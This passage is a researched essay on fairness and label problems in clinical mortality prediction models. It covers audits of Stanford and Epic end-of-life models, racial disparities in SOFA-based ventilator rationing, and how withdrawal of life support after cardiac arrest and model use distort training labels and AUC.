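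About 25% of the pilot's patients completed advance care planning, compared with 3.7% across Stanford oncology. Nobody randomized the clinics, and the coaches probably account for much of the difference, so we can't tell from the pilot how much the model helped. Oncologists who recorded a discussion of prognosis with a high-priority patient typically took 65 days from the first email to do so.

### Asking doctors instead of waiting for deaths

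The audit covered Stanford's inpatient model and Epic's End of Life Care Index, which scores every patient in the health system, in or out of the hospital. The index has 46 inputs, including age, sex, insurance status, diagnoses and laboratory results. Stanford's model has 13,189, many of them records of tests and procedures doctors ordered over the past year. Neither model uses race as an input.

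Lu and colleagues asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or two years for primary care patients. They counted "no" as a judgment that the patient was at high risk. They used doctors' answers because checking the predictions against deaths would have taken at least a year. Most of the doctors received chocolates for taking part. In inpatient oncology, two of the audit's authors answered for their own patients.

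| Setting and model | Cases | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | High-risk answers per death predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Inpatient oncology, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Inpatient oncology, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

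When either model flagged a patient, the doctors usually agreed. But Epic's index missed most of the patients whom doctors considered high-risk. In primary care, it flagged only two of the 25 such patients aged 61 to 80.

The ratios in the last column are more useful for comparing groups of patients than for judging either model's accuracy. They make both models look as if they badly underestimate risk, but a doctor can be unsurprised by a death without having expected it. Doctors put 44% of the hospital medicine cases at high risk, while only 24% of the inpatients in Stanford's earlier test died within a year. The primary care figure is an even poorer guide to accuracy because it compares a two-year question with a one-year prediction. Epic also warns in its documentation that the score is not a calibrated probability, as Gensheimer and colleagues noted in their 2025 comparison.

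### The Hispanic patients Epic's index missed

In inpatient oncology, the two doctors gave high-risk answers in 22 cases involving Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". Epic's index flagged two of the 22 cases, and none of the 13 involving men. Among all other patients, it flagged 26 of 83 high-risk cases (31%), a figure calculated from the published counts.

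A simple exact test comparing 2 of 22 with 26 of 83 gives a P value of about 0.055, and the same test for the men gives about 0.02. Both figures overstate the evidence. The cases are hospital stays, so one man admitted several times could account for several of the 13. The audit also examined dozens of subgroups, and a few would look bad by chance.

If the gap is real, either the index underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, because the doctors judged a similar share of this group to be at high risk (73%, compared with 70% overall). They accept that nobody can be certain without an objective outcome such as death.

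Age is another possible explanation. The index flagged none of the 11 high-risk oncology cases in which the patient was between 21 and 40. It doesn't include cancer stage, which hospitals don't record reliably in a form the software can use, so it may rate a young person with advanced cancer as fairly healthy. If the Hispanic patients were younger than the others, the index may have missed them for that reason. The audit broke its results down by ethnicity and sex together but not by ethnicity and age. Patients miss the same conversation whatever the cause, but a hospital would need to know the cause to fix the problem. For example, adding cancer stage might solve the problem if the cause is age but do little if the cause is poor access to care.

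The label "Other" is unreliable. Lu and colleagues warn that the race and ethnicity in hospital records often don't match what patients report.

### Does Stanford's model avoid human bias?

Stanford's own model had a positive predictive value of 29% for the same group in hospital medicine, compared with 80% overall. But the 29% is two patients out of seven, and elsewhere in the paper Lu and colleagues treat results based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive.

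This group's positive predictive value was likely to be lower even if the model worked equally well for everyone, because positive predictive value falls when fewer people have the outcome, and doctors judged only six of the group's 38 cases (16%) to be high risk. At the model's overall sensitivity and false-positive rate, about 49% of flags would be correct, or three or four of the seven in this group. The actual result, two of seven, is not clearly different. A false flag in this program also leads only to an unnecessary offer of a conversation. The model missed four of the six high-risk cases, which would matter more if the numbers were large enough to trust.

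The doctors could see Stanford's flag, but not Epic's score, when they answered the question. One oncologist said they sometimes checked the flag for patients with rarer cancers. Checking it would make Stanford's model look more accurate than it is. It could also hide a failure in one group, because a doctor may feel reassured when a patient has no flag. Lu and colleagues had to drop about 45% of the doctors' usable answers from the analysis of Stanford's model, mostly because they couldn't match those answers to a prediction.

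A year after the audit, Stanford Medicine wrote in its case study that its model makes predictions "without social, political, economic, and cultural unconscious bias" of the kind that may affect human judgment. The case study describes the audit's methods and the hours it took, but not its results for different groups of patients.

The claim is partly right, since a model applies the same formula to everyone and can't dislike a patient or feel awkward about an interpreter. But its inputs are largely records of what people did. A patient whose doctors ordered fewer tests may get a different score from an equally sick patient whose doctors ordered more. Gensheimer and colleagues found that a billing code for advance care planning was one of the features that most often lowered predicted survival in Stanford's cancer model. If clinicians had held fewer of these talks with Hispanic patients,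 the model would tend to rate those patients as healthier and put them lower on the list for a talk.

The audit can't support the claim either, because it graded the model against human judgment and so couldn't detect a bias that the doctors shared. The tests of Mayo's models had the same limit. In hospital medicine, doctors gave high-risk answers for about 70% of Asian patients and under 20% of Hispanic patients recorded as "Other". This gap surprised Lu and colleagues, and it could reflect differences in age and illness, in the doctors' judgment, or both. The clearest failure the audit found was in Epic's model, and it doesn't prove that Stanford's is biased. But the case study still has no good evidence that Stanford's model is free of bias.

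### What the audit cost

The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time in each of the three settings, spread over eight to ten months. The doctors' answers took only about seven of those hours, and organizing the chocolates took 24. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours, because they would not have to write and revise the code again.

That is a small effort compared with training 800 clinicians. It is less clear that a hospital would act on the results. Respondents to a survey after the presentations all said that performance in subgroups would affect the decision to use a model, but all ten responses came from people who had co-authored the audit.

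### Checking Epic's index against deaths

The 2025 study by Gensheimer and colleagues used actual deaths, so it avoids the audit's main weakness. They compared Epic's index with Stanford's cancer model in outpatients with metastatic cancer. Of the 1,283 patients with enough follow-up, 297 died within a year. Stanford's model had an AUC of 0.82, while Epic's index had an AUC of 0.73, well below the 0.86 Epic had reported for cancer patients.

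At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index flagged 484 patients, of whom 186 (38%) died within a year. Doctors in the audit had agreed with 88% of its flags at the same threshold. Some of the gap exists because hospital inpatients are sicker than outpatients, but the gap also suggests that a doctor's agreement is a lenient test of the index.

Gensheimer and colleagues set the threshold for Stanford's model so that it also flagged 484 patients, and they report a positive predictive value of 65%. That can't be right, because 297 people died, and flagging all of them would give a value of 61%. The reported sensitivity of 75% implies a value of about 46%. Stanford's model still did better, as expected given that it was trained on Stanford's own cancer patients.

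The comparison only partly answers the question about Hispanic patients. Epic's AUC was 0.71 for the 163 Hispanic patients and 0.74 for the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Stanford's model had a similar gap, 0.79 against 0.83. So neither model was clearly worse at ranking Hispanic patients against each other than at ranking the other patients. But AUC can't show whether Hispanic patients' scores are all too low, which is the kind of error the audit suggested. Detecting that error would require the sensitivity for each group, which the study doesn't report.

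### When an overestimate costs a ventilator

Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% risk of dying when her true risk is 30%. If the hospital offers conversations to everyone above 25%, she isn't offered one. But if the hospital is short of ventilators and gives them to the patients most likely to survive, the same error raises her priority. A patient whose risk the model overestimates gets an extra conversation in the first case and possibly no ventilator in the second.

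The second use was a real possibility during the pandemic. Many US states had crisis standards of care, which are plans for rationing intensive care. Most of these plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the points. A higher total indicates a sicker patient, who would get lower priority under these plans.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested the score on 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. Among patients with scores below 6, who had top priority under a Pennsylvania plan, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died. The score's kidney component seems to be part of the reason. It depends on creatinine, a waste product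 in the blood that tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function.

Miller and colleagues then raised the cutoff for Black patients until the death rates among everyone who qualified were equal, which took two extra points. They concluded that in a severe shortage, the Pennsylvania plan would have wrongly denied Black patients top priority in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of Black patients' stays. The New York and Maryland plans, which had looser cutoffs, would have done so in 9.0% and 6.5%.

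Those counts are probably too high. The 2,601 stays are those of Black patients who scored 6 or 7. By a calculation from the published tables, 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores. The difference is real, but the size of the error is much less well established than its direction, and moving every Black patient in this range up and no White patients would probably overcorrect.

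Other studies found differences in the same direction. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) reported that SOFA and two similar scores overpredicted deaths in every group, especially among African American and Hispanic patients. It drew partly on the same database as Miller's study, so it is not independent confirmation. Two other studies used newer data from patients hospitalized with COVID-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (2021) found that Black patients in Yale's hospitals were more likely than White patients to score 6 or above, enough to lose top priority under the Pennsylvania plan. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (2021) also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths.

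### Would adding age fix the score?

In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the SOFA score by adding age. They studied 7,660 patients who needed life support between 2020 and 2022, about 90% of them with COVID-19. They built the new score on data from Chicago-area hospitals and tested it at BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. There, SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing, and adding age raised it to 0.62.

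| Group in the St. Louis test | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA plus age | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Black | 13.6% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 11.9% | 8.9% |

Accounting for age narrowed the gaps but did not close them, and it made little difference for Black patients. The figures for Hispanic patients come from only 58 people. Hermsen and colleagues also counted a transfer to hospice as a death, so if families in one group chose hospice less often, that group would appear to survive more often than the score predicted.

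The larger errors were across age groups. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Correcting for age would probably save more lives in a shortage, but each decade of age would count against a patient as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from a federal civil rights office. Even with a more accurate score, a hospital would still have to decide whether to give older people lower priority.

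### An accurate score can still ration unequally

In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their intensive care patients in case they ran out of ventilators. They never ran out, so nobody lost care because of a score. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) looked at what would have happened to the 498 patients with complete data if ventilators had run out. The system combined each patient's SOFA score with their other illnesses or, later, a doctor's estimate of their long-term survival.

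Twelve of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 others (8.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant, and with one fewer Black patient in that group the P value would have been about 0.10. The score ranked patients about equally well within each race, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. Most of the Black patients (72%) had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the White patients. When Riviello and colleagues looked separately at patients with and without the disease, they found no difference in priority by race. The Black patients in the lowest group may have been sicker, in which case a better calibrated score would not have helped them.

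Riviello and colleagues argue that such a system could still be unjust if racism had helped make the patients sicker. They simulated a severe shortage in which only the top group received ventilators, and assumed that everyone else would die. There were 18 extra deaths among the 41 ventilated Black patients (44%), compared with 58 among the 203 others (29%). A random lottery would have avoided judging anyone by their health, but it led to 88 extra deaths, compared with 76 under the score. In a milder shortage, the lottery caused 23 extra deaths and the score caused eight. The lottery didn't consistently help any racial group.

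A hospital that wants to save the most lives therefore has a reason to keep using a score even if its effects are unequal. If the hospital also wants to avoid worsening existing inequality, it has to accept saving fewer lives or change something besides the score, such as the number of beds in the areas with the most disease.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm came from the choice of label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that chose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. The software therefore gave them lower scores, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients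 with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical center, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

The harm here came from an underestimate, as it did for the patients Epic's index missed. Like a cost label, Mayo's referral label can be distorted by poor access to care. Using death as the label largely avoids this problem, but poor access can still distort the scores through the model's inputs, as skipped blood tests did for the Pennsylvania model during the pandemic.

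### Checking the use as well as the model

A hospital can't approve a model as fair once and then use it for anything, because the harm depends on the use. The hospital most needs to know which groups the model misses when it's used for a conversation list, and whose risk it overestimates when it's used for rationing. An audit that checked only for missed groups would not have found the problem with SOFA.

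This is harder with a clinical agent because it may be able to use one risk score for many actions. Stanford could tell its oncologists not to use the survival predictions for treatment decisions. An agent that schedules conversations and also advises on intensive care beds could use the same score for both unless its developers prevent it. It is safer to require a separate audit for each action before the agent can use the score for it.

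It also helps to count which patients receive the action, as the Tennessee trial did when it reported palliative care visits for patients not recorded as non-Hispanic white. This would show whether a nurse's calls or a coach's invitations made up for a skewed list or made the skew worse.

Small groups will remain a problem for any such audit, so Lu and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more patients from them. Otherwise, a hospital could spend another 115 hours on an audit and still have only seven patients from a group with which to judge its model's fairness.

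## Deaths that follow from the prognosis: coma after cardiac arrest

Many deaths in intensive care follow from a doctor's prediction, so a date of death is not as objective a label as it looks compared with a referral or a medical bill. Coma after cardiac arrest is a well-studied example.

Cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen, and many revived patients stay unconscious for days. Ventilators and other life support keep them alive while doctors use reflexes, scans and other tests to judge whether they will wake. If the doctors see no hope, most families agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record then shows a poor prognosis followed by a death, so a wrong prognosis looks the same as a correct one. Doctors were making these self-fulfilling predictions long before anyone trained a model on the results.

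### How many deaths follow a withdrawal

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at a Pittsburgh medical center between 2010 and 2022. Of the 1,677 who died, 867 (52%) died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Another 564 died of organ failure or a second arrest, and 246 were brain-dead.

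The share varies between hospitals. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) reports a little over a third at one hospital, for out-of-hospital arrests from 2022 to 2026. A German study, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), found that almost all deaths from brain injury followed withdrawal of life support. Doctors there limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

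European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before judging the prognosis. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals took place within 37 hours of the arrest. Of the patients who recovered, half had not woken by 47 hours and a quarter had not by 91 hours.

### Would any of these patients have recovered?

Researchers can only estimate what would have happened to patients if their life support had not been withdrawn, by looking at similar patients who stayed on it. In *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019), 21% of such matched patients had a good outcome.

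Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, asked the same question about withdrawals that respected the 72-hour rule. They took 497 such patients from two international trials. For comparison they used patients from South Korea and Italy, in studies where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support. They matched patients on age, details of the arrest and the number of bad signs on the guideline's tests, such as absent reflexes or no response in the brain when doctors stimulate a nerve. At most one of the matched patients in the withdrawal group recovered well. The patients who stayed on life support did better:

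| Matched patients who kept life support | Good outcome at six months | Alive with severe disability |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, all | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 of 298 (14%) |
| Italy, all | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 of 166 (22%) |
| South Korea, two or more bad signs | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Italy, two or more bad signs | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 (25%) |

In the paper's abstract, 18% and 26% are the recovery rates for patients with at most one bad sign, but in the results section they are the rates for all the matched patients. Nobody with two or more signs recovered, so the rates among patients with at most one must have been higher.

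These rates may still overstate how many patients would have recovered if doctors had continued support. Doctors at the bedside see things that no matching formula includes, so the patients whose support they withdrew may have been sicker than their matches. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the entire cohorts, including those who never faced a withdrawal, about 31% to 32% had a good outcome whether or not their doctors could withdraw support. This similarity doesn't rule out deaths that continued support would have prevented. If 18% of the 497 would have recovered, that is about 89 people, or 3% of the 2,768 patients in the trials, and other differences between the countries could easily hide a gap of that size.

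Elmer and colleagues instead asked 38 specialists from several countries to review all the Pittsburgh patients with uncertain outcomes. Groups of three or four watched a presentation of each case, including the original brain scans. Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued. The reviews took 1,032 hours of the specialists' time.

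In 913 of 1,431 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. The abstract describes this as 64% of patients who died after withdrawal, but the 1,431 include 564 who died of organ failure or a second arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have withheld some treatments. A 1% chance is a low threshold, though doctors in an earlier survey considered it important. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases (14%), and all of them did in just 18. The median estimate was below 1%.

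The experts' median is hard to reconcile with recovery rates of 18% to 26% among the matched patients. The patients differed, and the matching probably missed some of the sickest patients' problems, but the experts may also have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and most had trained without finding out what happens when life support continues. They recognized 30 patients who had recovered, but this was fairly easy because the presentations covered events up to discharge. It seems safe to conclude that some of the patients who died would have recovered with continued life support, but how many is uncertain.

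### What a model learns from the deaths

Here are three invented groups of 100 comatose patients each. Within each group, doctors can't tell who would recover, so they withdraw life support from some of them at random.

| Test result | Would recover if support continued | Support withdrawn | Recoveries on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad sign | 60 | 10 | 54 |
| One ambiguous sign | 20 | 80 | 4 |
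| Several reliable signs | 0 | 80 | 0 |

If a model counts every death as a failure to recover, it learns that patients with the ambiguous sign have a 4% chance of recovery, when the true figure is 20%. They look almost as hopeless as the patients in the last row. If another hospital withdrew support from only 20 of 100 such patients, its records would show 16 recoveries. A model trained there would learn a 16% chance for patients with identical injuries, only because the doctors withdrew support less often.

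Testing the model on the first hospital's next 300 patients would not expose the error. If doctors kept withdrawing support at the same rate, about 4% of patients with the ambiguous sign would recover, and the model would look perfectly calibrated. (Doctors who trusted its 4% might also withdraw support more often, a separate problem covered in the next section.)

Doctors learn from the same deaths. Elmer and colleagues point out that clinicians develop expertise through feedback, and a death after withdrawal of life support seems to show that the pessimistic doctor was right. A junior doctor who sees 80 such deaths has little reason to question the ambiguous sign behind the prognosis.

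### Ten models that look equally good

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) examined how much a model's predictions depend on how these deaths are handled in the data. They use "label indeterminacy" for cases where some true labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. More records of the same kind would not solve the problem.

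They had data on 2,676 patients from a single hospital, and the true outcome was unknown for 1,650 of them (62%) because doctors had withdrawn life support. Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models of the same type, changing only how they handled the unknown outcomes. For some models they used the expert panel's ratings. They tested every model on patients with known outcomes, then compared the models' predictions for the rest. Six of the ten show the range:

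| How the model handles withdrawn patients | AUC on known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumes none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copies the outcome of the most similar patient who kept support | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Uses every expert's rating | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Uses the most optimistic expert's rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
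| Uses experts only when all put the chance at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

A hospital choosing by AUC would have no reason to prefer any of these models. Yet for 323 of the withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so the disagreement wasn't only that some models predicted higher chances for everyone. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of recovery above 70%, while the one that copied the most similar patient predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the two models' predictions were reversed.

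The 19.6% figure depends on which methods are compared. Copying a single similar patient is a crude method, and for 202 of the 323 patients, its predictions conflicted with those of the model that assumes nobody would have recovered. Schoeffer and colleagues also converted each expert rating to the top of its range, so "1 to 5%" became 5%. One mildly hopeful expert could therefore lift a patient's average above the 1% cutoff.

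The problem also arises with two common methods, which are to leave out patients whose life support was withdrawn or to assume that none of them would have recovered. Models built in these two ways gave conflicting predictions for 111 patients, about 7% of those whose life support was withdrawn. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a guide to whether life support should continue, so the choice between the two methods could affect whether a patient lives.

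### Scoring a model against the experts

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, propose giving each model two sets of scores, one for patients whose outcome is known and one for the rest. They studied 2,497 patients from the same registry, using the expert ratings that Elmer and colleagues had collected. The outcome was known for 1,068. For the other 1,429, of whom 867 had died after a withdrawal, they compared the model's prediction with the experts' average.

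They trained a neural network to predict the known outcomes and to stay close to the experts on the unknown ones, and varied the weight on each goal. They measured accuracy on known outcomes partly with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of recovery and what happened (1 for recovery, 0 for none).

| Weight on the experts | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
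|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC again does not show the difference, but the Brier scores show that agreement with the experts made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so a model that gave every patient a 68% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.22. Both models that used the experts scored worse. The one with the strong weight came close to the experts largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including patients for whom every expert had seen some hope.

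The trade-off is probably less severe than it appears in the table. Shen and colleagues also weighted each known poor outcome 8 or 32 times as heavily as a recovery in these two models, which by itself lowers predictions. A simpler model, trained with the experts' average as the label, had a gap of 16 points and a Brier score of 0.173.

The 41-point gap also has a cause unrelated to labels. The experts saw brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity, while the model had only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and an early test of movement. The model's estimates may look optimistic partly because they didn't account for what the scans showed.

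### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to leave out withdrawn patients. This works in the invented example if four of the 20 patients who had the ambiguous sign and kept support recover, because the model then learns the correct recovery rate of 20%. But if doctors can partly tell who will do well, those 20 might include ten who recover, and the model would learn a rate of 50%. Researchers can try to correct for this by giving extra weight to the remaining patients who most resemble the withdrawn ones, but this fails if doctors always withdraw support from a certain kind of patient or act on information missing from the data, such as what the family told them. Schoeffer and colleagues found both problems in their own records.

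Expert labels substitute opinions for the missing outcomes. The labels are expensive, and in 48% of the Pittsburgh cases the experts disagreed about whether the patient had at least a 1% chance of recovery. If the experts share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew support, a model trained on their labels will learn it too.

A competing-risks model treats waking, withdrawal of life support and death from other causes as separate events, any of which prevents the others. In *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023) built such models with data from 922 patients, and the models update each patient's chances as new brain recordings arrive. To advise on whether to continue life support, the method calculates the chance of waking assuming that support is not withdrawn.

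This uses the days before a withdrawal, which researchers lose if they drop the patient, and it was at least as accurate as simpler versions. It also avoids recording a withdrawal as a natural death. But it still assumes that patients whose support was withdrawn would have fared like similar patients who kept it, which is also the main weakness of leaving them out.

Of these remedies, only waiting longer produces real outcomes. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome.

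Repeating the tests made them more reliable. The first reflex test wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 18% of patients who later did well, while the last test within two weeks did so in 3%. For recordings of brain activity, this error rate fell from 10% to zero. One patient who had two signs of a poor outcome in the first week had none in the second and recovered well.

Some trials now set a minimum wait before withdrawing life support. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes the STEPCARE trial's rule that doctors should not withdraw support for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours. A longer wait would give researchers better labels, but patients would spend more days in intensive care, and more of them would survive with severe brain damage.

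Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something else, such as how experts judged similar cases, or showing doctors how much the answer depends on arbitrary choices. This gives up the direct answer families want, but it could be useful in a clinical agent. If two reasonable ways of labeling the deaths give a patient chances of 1% and 10%, the agent could report the conflict and ask for a second opinion before anyone acts on either number.

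### When continuing does more harm

Many doctors would reply that these studies count withdrawing support too early as a mistake, but not continuing it for patients who then survive with severe disability. Lagebrant's matched groups had about four survivors with severe disability for every five patients who recovered well. Among patients with two or more bad signs, continuing support seems to have produced only survivors with severe disability. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 69 of the 303 patients with such signs whose support was withdrawn would have lived, all with a poor outcome. Many people would not want that life, and a family can reasonably choose withdrawal even when some chance of recovery remains. Elmer and colleagues say their results don't show whether any particular withdrawal was wrong.

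Some prognoses are also reliable. None of the 202 Korean and Italian patients with two or more bad signs had a good outcome, and neither did any of the 16 German patients who had them in the second week. The 202 cases can't rule out a true recovery rate of nearly 2%, but the agreement between countries is good evidence that these deaths were not just the result of pessimism.

The German withdrawals also look mostly well founded. Goetze and colleagues compared 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early with patients whose care continued. The 39 had test results at least as bad as those of continued-care patients who went on to do poorly. A model trained only on the continued-care group predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 withdrawal patients with complete data, but only a 20% chance for one 36-year-old. Goetze and colleagues think other serious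 illnesses explain such exceptions, but they did not examine the reasons for individual decisions.

However, the reliable signs don't give a clear prognosis for most patients. In the second week, 67 of the 99 German patients with enough test results had no bad sign, and about half of those 67 had a poor outcome. A doctor hardly needs a model for a patient with several reliable signs. A prediction would be most useful for the other patients, but their records are also the most likely to show a death after withdrawal of life support in someone who could have recovered.

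The studies also define recovery differently. Elmer and colleagues count a patient who leaves the hospital conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, because many such patients improve later. Lagebrant and colleagues, who assessed patients at six months, count dependence as a poor outcome. A family deciding whether to continue life support needs to know which definition a prediction uses.

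## How use of a model changes its own accuracy: a proof and a simulation

Withdrawals of life support distorted the coma records before anyone trained a model on them. When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it distorts the records further, because the predictions then influence who dies. In the invented group with the ambiguous sign, doctors who trusted the model's estimate of a 4% chance of recovery might withdraw support from all 100 patients instead of 80. Nobody would recover, and the next version of the model, trained on their records, would predict no chance of recovery for a group in which 20 could have woken.

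Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where a model in use changes the data that developers later use to test or retrain it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces the idea back almost a century to work on economic forecasting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 publications, distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, such as doctors withdrawing life support after a prediction of death, from self-negating ones. In a self-negating loop, a prediction that a patient will soon be back in the hospital can lead to a follow-up visit that prevents the return.

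### More deaths and a higher AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better prognosis. Fast-growing tumors kill sooner but also respond better to radiation, so the center takes radiotherapy away from the patients who were benefiting from it.

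Suppose the center has 1,000 patients, half with slow tumors and half with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. It then treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%, and survival in the untreated fast group falls to 25%.

| | Center treats everyone | Center treats only slow tumors |
|---|---|---|
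| Slow tumors: survivors / deaths | 300 / 200 | 300 / 200 |
| Fast tumors: survivors / deaths | 200 / 300 | 125 / 375 |
| All deaths | 500 | 575 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

An appendix to the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Because the model predicts survival, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumors, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast tumors. When the center treats everyone, both are 300/500, so the AUC is 60%. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 300/425 (70.6%) and specificity is 375/575 (65.2%), so the AUC is 67.9%.

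The AUC rises because the 75 extra deaths all occur in the group that the model already ranked as less likely to survive. This widens the gap between the two groups' death rates, so the model's ranking better separates patients who survive from those who die.

If radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumors, as van Amsterdam and colleagues assume, the center could have spared just as many people the side effects by treating only the fast tumors. That policy would have caused no extra deaths and left the AUC at 0.60. A committee choosing between the two policies by AUC would pick the one with 75 more deaths.

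### What the proof assumes

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse on average under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes some models that help patients. For example, if doctors give a new drug only to people with a good prognosis and the drug works, the AUC rises.

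The setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome, and patients who differ in one yes-or-no characteristic. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups, while the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one group, and the direction of the change in AUC shows whether the groups' outcomes have moved apart or closer together.

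| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good prognosis | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Poor prognosis | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row, and its result doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. Whenever doctors take an effective treatment away from the group with the poor prognosis, those patients do worse and the AUC rises. This holds however accurate the model was on past records, so testing it on old data would not have revealed the problem to the center. In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

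The paper's real-world parallel is small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. The paper doesn't show that these scores have harmed anyone. Its definition of harm covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In the example, 500 people avoided the side effects of radiotherapy, and some might accept a lower chance of surviving six months to avoid those effects. In a shortage, treating everyone may not be possible.

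### When good calibration is a bad sign

A calibration check would have exposed the problem at the cancer center, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 25% now survive.

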